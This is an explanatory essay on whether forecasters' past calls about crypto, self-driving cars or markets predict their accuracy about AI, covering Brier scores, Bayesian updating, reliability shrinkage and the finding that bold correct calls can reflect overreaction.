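# When expert track records in one technology predict accuracy about another

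## What could a forecaster's past calls tell us about a new technology?

A forecaster's track record is the set of their past predictions that have since come true or failed. Track records matter most when an audience cannot check a prediction for itself. This is the case with artificial intelligence, because much of the public argument is about systems, profits and dangers that do not exist yet. Listeners instead judge a new prediction by what the forecaster said about other subjects, such as cryptocurrency, self-driving cars or the housing market. Whether they should depends on transfer, the tendency of people who are accurate on one subject to be accurate on another.

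One common argument is that a person was right about crypto, so we should listen to them on AI. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on experts who fear an AI-driven market crash, it introduced the economist Dean Baker as someone who had warned of the stock bubble of the late 1990s and who later, worried about house prices, had sold his Washington condo before they slumped. Forecasters also make this argument about themselves. The technology writer Ed Zitron is a skeptic, meaning a public commentator who predicts that a technology will disappoint. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he lists the bubbles he has attacked since 2021, including NFTs, and adds that he said something was wrong at the crypto exchange FTX months before it collapsed.

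In the other version, a person promised self-driving cars, so we should ignore them on AI. People usually use it against boosters, commentators who predict that a technology will succeed greatly. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, asked whether people should listen to him, and pointed to the self-driving taxis he had promised and not yet delivered.

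Neither version is silly. A past call is some evidence about the person who made it, but evidence of what, exactly?

### What a correct call can reflect

Someone who predicted in 2021 that crypto would crash may be good at forecasting in general, know a great deal about crypto, predict failure for every new technology, or have been lucky. Most track records probably reflect a mix of all four, and each explanation has a different implication for how much to trust the same person's predictions about AI.

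General forecasting skill would improve forecasts on any subject. It includes habits such as asking how often similar things have happened before and revising an estimate when news comes in. There is decent evidence that such a skill exists. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), 743 people spent two years forecasting 199 political and economic events in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Participants who did well on one region of the world, or one format of question, tended to do well on the others, and a single common factor accounted for a large part of the differences between people. *Lured by the Consensus* (2014) reports that stock analysts who forecast well for one firm are also likely to forecast well for the other firms they follow. Moving from crypto to AI is a bigger change of subject than moving from one foreign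 election or company to another. Still, if someone's correct call on crypto came from general skill, we should expect their AI forecast to be better than average, whatever it predicts.

Knowledge of a subject helps people forecast within it but carries over less well to other subjects. In the same tournament, scores on tests of political facts correlated with accuracy about as strongly as measures of intelligence did (a modest 0.22 in each case). But someone who predicted the crypto crash because they understood how exchanges handled customers' money has learned little from this about what a language model will be able to do in two years. Some of their knowledge may carry over where the subjects overlap, for example in how investors fund young companies, but elsewhere it gives them no advantage.

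A lean is a habit of predicting success, or of predicting failure, for new technologies in general. A forecaster with a lean will make the same prediction about AI as about earlier technologies, and having been right before is no evidence that the prediction is right this time. Molly White, a software engineer known for criticizing crypto, describes this temptation in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024). After so long in that niche, White wrote, it was "all too easy" to look at another mania and assume it was the same. White put off writing about AI for that reason, tried the tools, and found them useful for proofreading and more so for coding, but still came away feeling pretty similar about AI and blockchains. Someone who saw only White's two verdicts could not tell whether they came from a lean or from examining each technology separately.

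Past accuracy that came from luck does not predict accuracy about a new technology. Dan Luu notes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that a person could be right every time for entirely wrong reasons, or could reason well and still be wrong. Reading a forecaster's reasons helps to distinguish these cases, but it requires some knowledge of the subject and work that people who cite a track record are usually trying to avoid.

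Only general forecasting skill should carry over in full from one technology to another. A forecaster's crypto record therefore helps predict their accuracy on AI to the extent that it came from general skill. Knowledge that applies to both subjects should add a little.

### How to score a forecast

Separating these ingredients requires resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are known, so that answers to them can be scored. Such questions are harder to write than they seem. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. People could have argued afterwards about what counted as significant, so the question defined it as at least 20 people infected and five casualties.

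The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that Bitcoin will end the year higher, and it does. The squared gap is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The same forecaster gives a 30% chance that a certain exchange will fail, and it fails: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The average is 0.265. Somebody who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so one good call and one bad one have left this forecaster slightly behind a person who knows nothing. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, since a person who really believes 70% cannot expect to gain by announcing 95%. (Mellers and colleagues use an older version that adds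 up the gaps for both "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. On that scale their participants averaged 0.30, against 0.53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.)

Two different virtues lower a Brier score. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. It is possible to have the first with none of the second, by always stating the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Imagine ten much-advertised technologies of which two succeed, and four people who forecast all ten:

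| Forecaster | Stated probability of success | On the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0% for all ten | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Always says yes | 100% for all ten | 2 of 10 | 0.80 |
| States the base rate | 20% for all ten | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| Tells them apart | 70% for the two successes, 10% for the others | 10 of 10 | 0.026 |

If eight out of ten technologies fail, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right about eight of them, despite having no ability to tell a good technology from a bad one. If eight succeed, a forecaster who always predicts success will have the same record. A count of correct calls therefore means little until we know the base rate of success, which is itself open to dispute because it depends on which technologies we include.

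A lean can even look like skill. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that splits forecasting error into the three parts in its title, and illustrates them with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no further information, the right answer is the base rate, 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this movement comes from information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, and this error is bias, the counterpart of a lean. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one will also move between 0% and 50%, but this movement is noise.

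Over many rounds, Brier scores rank these forecasters correctly. The informed forecaster averages 0.125, the one who sticks to the base rate about 0.19, the biased one 0.20 and the noisy one 0.25, where lower is better. A single round can give a different ranking. If both tosses land heads, the biased forecaster, who said 36%, scores 0.41, which beats the 0.56 of the base-rate forecaster, who said 25%. If the unrelated toss also landed heads, the noisy forecaster said 50% and ties with the informed one. A famous call about crypto is like a single round. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event, but their model can do so with forecasts of many events.

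Forecasting researchers distinguish between accuracy, performance and skill. Accuracy is how close a single forecast came to the outcome. Performance is how well a person forecasts over a period, such as a tournament season. Skill is the lasting trait that makes some people predictably more accurate than others, and it can't be observed directly. In the simplest model, which comes from psychological test theory, an observed score is the person's true level plus error.

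Performance also depends on the task. Forecasting an event a week ahead is easier than forecasting it two years ahead, and some questions are easy for everybody. Participants in the tournament chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. Public commentators also choose what to forecast and when, but usually nobody adjusts for the difficulty of their forecasts. "She was right about crypto" therefore describes, at best, the accuracy of one forecast. A listener who trusts her about AI on that basis has to assume that the forecast reflects skill and that the skill extends beyond crypto.

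### Right about what, and by when?

Even the accuracy of that one forecast is often unclear, because "crypto will fail" is too vague to score. *Crypto's return puts no-coiner critics in an awkward spot* (Roberts, 2023) describes the mixed evidence in December 2023. FTX and many other crypto projects had collapsed, but Bitcoin stood near $44,000, up about 170% since January, the asset manager BlackRock had embraced crypto, and banks were adopting blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. A critic who had warned of fraud was right, one who had said in January that the price would keep falling was wrong, and one who had said that large financial firms would stay away was looking wrong too. Roberts has little patience with the critics, but the facts in the article make it hard to give them all a single grade.

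Claims about usefulness are even harder to score. White thinks blockchains do some things well, such as supporting bets on token prices or payments that nobody can reverse, but she mostly does not want those things. No later event will resolve that complaint, because it is partly a value judgement. A scorable claim would be more like "Bitcoin will trade below $20,000 on December 31, 2023", or "one of the five largest exchanges will stop withdrawals before July". Commentators rarely make claims this specific. Someone who says "crypto is a bubble" can take credit when the price drops and keep waiting when it rises.

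"Right about AI" needs the same treatment, and is even broader. It can refer to capability (what the systems can do) or timing (when they will do it). The bet that Wadhwa and Marcus offered Musk shows how much detail it takes to define even these two. Marcus drafted it for $100,000, and Wadhwa and others raised the pool to $500,000. It replaced the word AGI with five tests, of which a system would have to pass at least three: follow a film, follow a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify. With Musk's date of 2029 attached, the bet is almost specific enough to be scored when that date arrives. It is still looser than the bird flu question, because someone will have to decide what "competent" means for a cook. The tests also cover quite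 different abilities, so a person could be right about some and wrong about others.

A firm can lose money on a very capable system or earn well from a mediocre one, so predicting company finances is different from predicting technical progress. Baker was right about two bubbles and is now predicting a third. Because his warning concerns share prices, that record is more relevant than it first appears, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI models will keep improving. The internet kept growing after technology stocks crashed in 2000. When checking an AI skeptic's predictions, Luu compares the skeptic's statements about technology companies with the companies' reported revenue and profit, and treats statements about whether the models improve separately.

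Other claims concern AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs, disinformation or the electricity that data centers use. White's essay rates the tools as somewhat useful and objects mainly to harms of this sort, so a later jump in capability would not by itself refute it. Warnings of catastrophe are a separate kind of claim. Musk, whom Wadhwa and Marcus criticize for rosy promises, also told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Discounting everything he says about AI because he is a "booster" would mean dismissing a warning about danger because his robotaxis were late, and the two seem to have little to do with each other. Such warnings are also hard to score directly, because a disaster might leave nobody to do the scoring, and a 10% chance of disaster by 2040 is not refuted if none has happened by 2030.

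## How much can a few past calls reveal about skill?

A commentator who avoids this vagueness might clearly predict that four new technologies will fail, and be right about all four. If the same person then dismisses a fifth, how much the first four calls should count depends on what other kinds of forecaster would have made them too.

### Judgment or a lean?

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers come from no study. The listener supposes that the commentator is one of two kinds of person, with an even chance of each. A discerning forecaster dismisses 90% of the technologies that fail and endorses 70% of those that succeed. A blanket skeptic dismisses 95% of everything, good or bad. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the listener multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the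 person is discerning, divided by its probability if the person is a blanket skeptic. For a correct dismissal the ratio is 0.90/0.95, so after four of them:

odds = 1 × (0.90/0.95)⁴ ≈ 0.81, or a 45% chance of "discerning"

Four correct calls out of four have made the listener slightly less confident. A blanket skeptic is even more likely than a discerning forecaster to dismiss a technology that fails, so each correct dismissal counts a little in favor of the lean. After twenty in a row the chance of "discerning" would be down to 25%. One correct endorsement has a much larger effect, because blanket skeptics almost never endorse anything:

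odds = 0.81 × (0.70/0.05) ≈ 11.3, or a 92% chance of "discerning"

Four correct dismissals out of four would be impressive if the alternative were a guesser who flips a coin for each technology. Each correct dismissal would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50, and four of them would raise the chance of "discerning" to 91%. So the record is decent evidence that the commentator was not guessing, but it can't rule out a lean toward dismissal.

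The same test applies to a blanket booster, who endorses 95% of everything, so the ratio is 0.70/0.95 for a correct endorsement and 0.90/0.05 for a correct dismissal. The table gives the chance that the person is discerning, starting from even odds against each alternative.

| Record | Against a guesser | Against a blanket skeptic | Against a blanket booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct dismissals | 91% | 45% | over 99% |
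| Four correct endorsements | 79% | over 99% | 23% |
| Four correct dismissals, one correct endorsement | 94% | 92% | over 99% |
| Four correct endorsements, one correct dismissal | 87% | over 99% | 84% |

Only the records with correct calls in both directions hold up against all three alternatives. (The booster's figures of 23% and 84% are lower than the skeptic's 45% and 92% because this discerning forecaster misses 30% of successes but only 10% of failures. Swap those two rates and the booster's figures become 45% and 92%.)

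Suppose the listener gives the fifth technology an even chance of success and assumes the commentator's habits have not changed. A dismissal from someone with four correct dismissals should lower that chance to about 42%. If the same person had also made one correct endorsement, the dismissal should lower it to about 28% instead.

The exact percentages depend on the invented rates, but the endorsement still counts for far more than any single dismissal if the skeptic is milder and dismisses 80% of everything. In that case, four correct dismissals raise the chance of "discerning" to 62%, and the endorsement raises it to 85%.

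### How well "always no" scores

Scott Alexander described this problem in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about experts who could be replaced by a rock with a slogan on it. One of them, the Futurist, dismisses every excited press release, predicting that cars will not fly and that people will keep using dollars instead of cryptocurrency. In the essay, the Futurist ends up with the best Brier score of anybody, but could still be replaced by a rock reading "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING".

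It is easy to see how the score could be that good. If 10% of hyped technologies succeed, a person who gives every one of them a 10% chance earns

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

which looks excellent next to the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the same figure for a weather forecaster in a dry place where it rains one day in ten. The Brier score breaks down into three parts: the uncertainty of the events themselves, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a penalty for poor calibration. A constant 10% forecast has no penalty and no credit. The whole 0.09 is uncertainty, and it is low because failure is so common. For this reason MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies. A critic's 0.09 on hyped technologies may reflect less skill than somebody else's 0.20 on close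 elections.

A discerning forecaster can make fewer correct calls than someone who always predicts failure. If ten of 100 technologies succeed, and the forecaster endorses seven of the successes and nine of the failures, they make 88 correct calls, compared with 90 for always predicting failure. Brier scores, where lower is better, rank the discerning forecaster ahead if they state sensible probabilities (about 44% for the technologies they endorse and 4% for the rest). They then score 0.068, compared with 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%. But the gap is small, and it would take about 170 technologies for it to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck.

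In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the Futurist would lose once people kept score. Anyone who puts almost no chance on every change scores badly when a change comes, and Mowshowitz cites the rise of cryptocurrency and the trading volume of NFTs. The size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a single miss is at most 1, so a flat 0% for the same 100 technologies averages 0.10, hardly worse than 0.09. The log score, a common alternative, uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so one success after a forecast of 0% brings an infinite penalty.

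Mowshowitz's stronger point is that it is often unclear which answer "nothing ever changes" implies. Countries collapse into dictatorship fairly often, for instance, so another collapse might not count as a change. With AI, the slogan could mean that models will stop improving or that they will keep improving at the usual rate.

A long record doesn't reliably reveal the rock's lack of skill either. In another of Alexander's examples, a queen's volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Her honest experts sometimes raise false alarms, while members of a cult always tell her that it is not erupting, and she promotes the cult. The chance of five hundred years passing without an eruption is about 61%.

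In 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent three months predicting whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that a critic, G. K. Gilbert, replied within two months that never predicting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, with no study of the weather. Finley still knew something, because he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, with 72 false alarms, according to the counts in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research body.

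The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a better measure that same year. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley predicted one, which gives 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52. A forecaster who always says no gets 0 − 0 and one who always says yes gets 1 − 1, so both score zero. The discerning forecaster in the example would score 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Peirce's measure requires a call about at least one success, so we can't calculate it for a commentator whose only known calls concern four failures.

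### How far to shrink a good score

The Bayesian example sorted people into types. Skill is more plausibly a matter of degree, and test statistics has a standard way of handling that. It starts from reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting skill and not luck. When reliability is low, most of the distance between a top scorer and an average one is luck, which will not repeat. So a listener should shrink the score toward the average, and then shrink it again if the subject changes:

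expected skill in the new field = observed score × √reliability × correlation of true skill between the fields

Skill and score are both in standard deviations from the average. The square root appears because it equals the correlation between a person's observed score and their true skill. Reliability grows with the number of questions, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives its value for n questions if a single question has reliability r:

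reliability of n questions = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Take r = 0.05 and a correlation between fields of 0.4. Both are illustrative, though 0.4 is close to the 0.39 and 0.31 that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found between experts' scores inside and outside their specialties. A commentator has scored two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of people:

| Questions | Reliability | Expected skill, same field | Expected skill, new field |
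|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 1.83 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

After four calls, the shortage of evidence and the change of subject each cut the estimate by roughly 60%. More calls in the old field reduce only the shortage of evidence, so the estimate for the new field can never exceed 0.80. If skill follows a bell curve, a person with this score on four calls has about a 63% chance of being better than average in the new field. With the same score on a hundred calls, the chance is about 78%, which is informative but a much weaker claim than "better than 98% of people".

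Even this is too generous to the commentator, because the listener usually wants to judge one prediction rather than the person's general skill, and a single forecast in the new field is also mostly luck. Assuming the same reliability per question, the next forecast from a commentator with a record of four calls should score about 0.07 standard deviations better than an average person's. With a record of a hundred calls, it should score about 0.16 better.

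*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects published estimates that can be used to check the figure of 0.05 for one question. For 515 participants in the intelligence agency's tournament, researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves of about 21, and the scores on the two halves correlated at about 0.75. That implies about 0.12 for a single question. With 0.12 in the formula, four calls would imply an expected skill of 0.48 in the new field, and a hundred would imply 0.77. But one question in that tournament probably contains more information than one public call, because participants could revise their forecasts as news came in and the researchers averaged their scores over the days a question stayed open. In a later tournament, the two halves correlated at only 0.36 for volunteers and 0.54 for paid online workers. The paid workers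 answered about 55 questions each, which implies about 0.04 per question.

Skill also seems to persist less than the split-half results suggest. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an earlier study that found correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's rankings in consecutive seasons of the first tournament, even though each season had over a hundred questions. Changes in effort may partly explain why the correlations weren't higher.

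How much a few forecasts reveal about skill depends heavily on the question format. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave 1,147 people sets of six questions about quantities such as exchange rates. In one format, people spread probabilities over ranges fixed by the researchers, and reliability varied from 0.06 to 0.56 depending on which six questions they got. In the other, they named the values themselves, for example the exchange rate with a 25% chance of being higher than the outcome, and reliability varied from 0.54 to 0.76. People answered different questions in the first and last surveys, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.26 when the ranges were fixed and at 0.58 when they named the values. The second format also confused some people, who gave numbers in an impossible order. A commentator who says how far a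 price will fall, with a range, therefore reveals more about their skill than one who says only that it will crash.

### How many questions it takes

The usual estimate is that it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck. A participant in the original tournament writes in their newsletter, Telling the Future, that it takes "on the order of 100 unique questions" to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky guessers. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that an organizer with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions and keep the top 2%.

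MacKay shows why the number is so large. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, and a worse one says 40% or 60%. The errors worsen the second forecaster's score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves it by about 0.1 on a single question. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of questions. The worse forecaster still gets the better score 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. Over four questions, the worse forecaster needs at least three lucky outcomes to get the better score, which happens 31% of the time.

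Smaller differences in skill take many more questions to detect. If the worse forecaster is only five points off, the same calculation gives 1,600 questions instead of 400. This helps explain why FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives a much higher estimate, over 1,000 hard questions. FutureSearch tests AI forecasters and wants to tell a good forecaster from a great one, which takes far more questions than telling a good one from a poor one.

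Luck matters more when the best record is chosen from many. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. Between two contestants, the one whose probabilities were five percentage points more accurate scored better only about 75% of the time. With 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate never won. The best contestants all gave nearly correct probabilities, so their scores were close together, while a few of the many less accurate contestants had errors that happened to lean toward the actual outcomes. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizable errors. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently, but acknowledges that real people, who read the same news, do not.

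MacKay's department runs a forecasting contest for football tournaments. He won the 2010 contest, which covered 64 World Cup matches, by a margin of 0.002. The colleague in second place had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to show skill, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

A short record can be useful if it has been scored properly. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in the previous season was the strongest predictor of their accuracy in the current one, stronger than measures based on their written reasons. The correlation rose considerably when the researchers required at least five forecasts in each season, and requiring ten added little. Many participants will have made more than the minimum of five, though. The forecasts were also numerical and answered questions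 that other people had answered too, which is rarely true of a commentator's calls.

Some calls reveal hardly anything about skill. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends questions on which better research consistently leads to better answers. That rules out the roll of a die and the price of Apple's stock on a given date, since nobody should expect to beat market prices consistently. The price of Bitcoin on a given date is a similar question. "Bitcoin will fall this year", which is among the crypto calls people cite most often, therefore reveals less than a prediction that a particular exchange could not repay its customers.

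An hour of testing would probably reveal more about a commentator's general forecasting ability than their calls on crypto would. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test, made up of reasoning tasks and some real forecasting questions, that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy across a wide variety of events. In the illustration above, four calls would explain about 17% of the variation in skill within their own field.

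### Linked calls and forgotten misses

All these calculations assume that each call is a separate test, but often it isn't. A person who dismissed cryptocurrency, then NFTs (tokens that record ownership of digital items on a blockchain) and then Web3 (a plan to rebuild internet services around such tokens) has made something close to one call. The three drew on the same investors and technology, and they rose and fell in the same boom and bust. Someone who was right about one, for good reasons or bad, was therefore very likely to be right about the others.

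A standard correction gives the number of independent calls that n linked ones are worth, where c is the correlation between the calls' luck:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Suppose the commentator's four calls are crypto, NFTs, Web3 and the collapse of a crypto exchange, and c is 0.8. The four calls are worth about 1.2 independent calls, and the expected skill in the new field drops from 0.33 to 0.19, almost what a single call would give. This correction helps boosters who were wrong, because someone who promoted crypto, NFTs, Web3 and the exchange in 2021 made roughly one mistake rather than four.

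Calls by different people can also be linked. Alexander imagines someone who is 99.9% sure that something will not happen and consults several experts, who all agree. The person becomes 99.999% sure, but should have stayed at 99.9% because the experts were applying the same rule of thumb. Likewise, the opinions of ten crypto critics who share a general distrust of Silicon Valley are not ten separate pieces of evidence about AI.

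Selective memory is an even bigger problem, because no formula can correct for calls that nobody wrote down. Someone who makes twenty yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin has a better than 99.8% chance of getting at least four right, and can then present only those four. Mowshowitz argues that audiences forget selectively too. When a skeptic defends the accepted view and turns out to be wrong, he says, people tacitly agree to forget it, and those who do remember say that the idea the skeptic rejected sounded ridiculous at the time. His example is Alexander's Skeptic, who condemned the drug fluvoxamine as a Covid treatment as fiercely as the treatments that did fail.

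Audiences also choose which forecasters to remember. If 1,000 commentators flipped coins on four technologies, about 60 would get all four right, and a journalist looking for someone who had predicted correctly would find them easily. Selection can also make a person look worse than they are. Critics can find four failed promises from almost anyone who has made twenty predictions, so readers can't learn much about Musk's judgment from a list of his missed deadlines unless they also see the ones he met.

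## Does one famous correct prediction show good judgment?

The business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derive this result from a formal model, then compare it with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists. Such predictions can look more impressive than a string of dismissals because the forecaster stood nearly alone. For example, a few economists warned before 2008 that falling house prices would bring down banks, and a few people bought Bitcoin when almost everybody else thought it worthless. If Denrell and Fang are right, colleagues who saw nothing coming may be the better forecasters.

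### Why overreaction catches rare events

The argument assumes that forecasters see evidence about the future that is partly right and partly misleading. Dramatic outcomes are rare, so a sensible forecaster discounts evidence that points to one. A forecaster who overreacts takes that evidence at face value and so predicts far more booms and crashes. Most of these predictions are wrong, but when a crash does come, the forecaster who overreacts is much more likely to have predicted it.

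Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and a "crash" is anything in the worst 5%. Forecasters see the outcome plus random noise. The best forecast is then

best forecast = signal × variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of noise)

If the noise has a variance of 2, a careful forecaster should divide the signal by three, while one who overreacts reports the signal unchanged. The table also includes a third forecaster, who is careful too but has much better information (noise with a variance of 0.25). Each makes 10,000 forecasts over a period with 500 crashes.

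| Forecaster | Crashes predicted | Correct | False alarms | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, weak information | 22 | 13 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Overreacts to weak information | 1,711 | 306 | 1,405 | 2.00 |
| Careful, strong information | 329 | 242 | 87 | 0.20 |

If a listener knows only that somebody predicted a particular crash, and thinks the first two types are equally common, the listener should be 96% sure that the person overreacts. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that audiences who miss this point may give forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks". Her warning covers people who foresee a wildly successful technology as well as those who foresee a market crash.

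The model applies only if people take noisy impressions at face value, which seems to be common. *From Noise to Bias* reports five experiments on forecasting demand for new products, and proposes that people use their noisy reading of the evidence as the forecast. This does little harm on average when they look at only one product. When they also choose which product to launch, they tend to pick one they have overrated, and so expect too much demand.

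Audiences check forecasts only after something dramatic has happened, which can make a poor forecaster look better than a good one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist", who had the same information but always added 2.5 standard deviations. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). This reversal disappeared when the information was good enough to make the outcomes fairly predictable.

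Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk of a disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody evaluates the warning unless the disaster happens, in which case the forecaster gains a great deal. Forecasters who don't warn of a disaster risk being blamed if it happens. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter, in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in November 2015, as Lerch and colleagues recount.

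### What the survey of economists found

Denrell and Fang took their field data from The Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters from July 2002 to July 2005. Roughly 50 economists make predictions in the survey every six months. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Economists who correctly predicted more of these extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the analyst who correctly predicted the most, six, had the worst record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to a 2013 interview with Denrell, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

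Denrell also gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, whose prediction was the closest in the last period studied. Sohn had expected high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. In the laboratory studies, people who made wild but successful bets were also the worst predictors on average, though others remembered them for their successes.

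The study covers only three years, and a writer on the trading blog Daily Speculations asks why the researchers did not use more years or newer ones. The writer also objects to the main statistic, a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's share of correct extreme calls and their average error, because anyone who strays far from the consensus will score higher on both measures.

The second objection is weaker than it sounds. If all the economists were equally bold, a lucky extreme call would reduce a person's average error, so chance alone should make the correlation slightly negative. A correlation of 0.53 means that some economists were consistently bolder than others and were less accurate as a result, as the model predicts. The first objection is harder to answer. Neither the experiments nor the model depends on those three years, but the model shows only that the effect can occur.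 Whether it occurs among real commentators depends on whether they differ more in how they react to information or in how good their information is.

The survey's extreme outcomes were also quite mild. If the average prediction for an interest rate was 2%, an outcome of 2.4% counted as extreme. That is far less drastic than a collapse of the banking system, and the period contained no crisis like that of 2008. So the survey is decent evidence that boldness reduces accuracy in routine economic forecasting, but much weaker evidence about the few people who foresaw a real crash.

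Bold predictions may reflect a forecaster's incentives rather than poor judgment. Denrell says they chose this survey because its forecasters, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the same panel, found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Independent consultants probably gain more from being noticed. A commentator who exaggerates for attention may privately hold sensible views, but an audience that hears only the exaggeration gets little benefit from them.

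### When a bold call counts in someone's favor

Including the third forecaster in the table, who has strong information, changes the conclusion. If all three types are equally common, a correct crash call raises the chance that the person is well informed from 33% to 43% and the chance that the person overreacts from 33% to 55%. It nearly rules out the careful forecaster with weak information. The listener should still expect larger errors from this person than from a random forecaster (an average squared error of 1.19 instead of 0.96), but can't tell from the call alone whether the person is well informed or overreacts.

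A listener who also knows about false alarms can distinguish the two kinds of forecaster much better. Suppose the listener has seen 20 forecasts from the same person, who predicted a crash only once and was right. A well-informed forecaster is about 15 times as likely to produce this record as one who overreacts, and the chance that the person is well informed rises to 86%. The rise comes from the other 19 forecasts, because a forecaster who overreacts would rarely make so many without predicting a crash.

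Repeated hits are evidence of skill only if skilled people catch more of the rare events than reckless people do, which requires very good information. In the table, the forecaster who overreacts catches more crashes than the well-informed one, so a second hit, with no information about false alarms, again slightly favors overreaction. Denrell likewise says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke.

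To avoid this trap, Lerch and colleagues suggest sorting cases by what the forecaster said, not by what happened. To judge someone who predicted the 2008 crisis, we should collect all their predictions of a crisis and count how many came true. The usual method starts from the crisis and looks for people who predicted it.

By stating probabilities, the careful forecaster could protect people against missed crashes as well as the forecaster who overreacts. With the same information, the forecaster who overreacts catches 293 more crashes but raises 1,396 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who considers a missed crash at least five times as bad as a false alarm. But the forecaster who overreacts starts predicting a crash when the evidence justifies a probability of only about 9%. If the careful forecaster stated that probability, listeners who wanted to prepare for a 9% risk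 could do so without pretending that a crash is likely.

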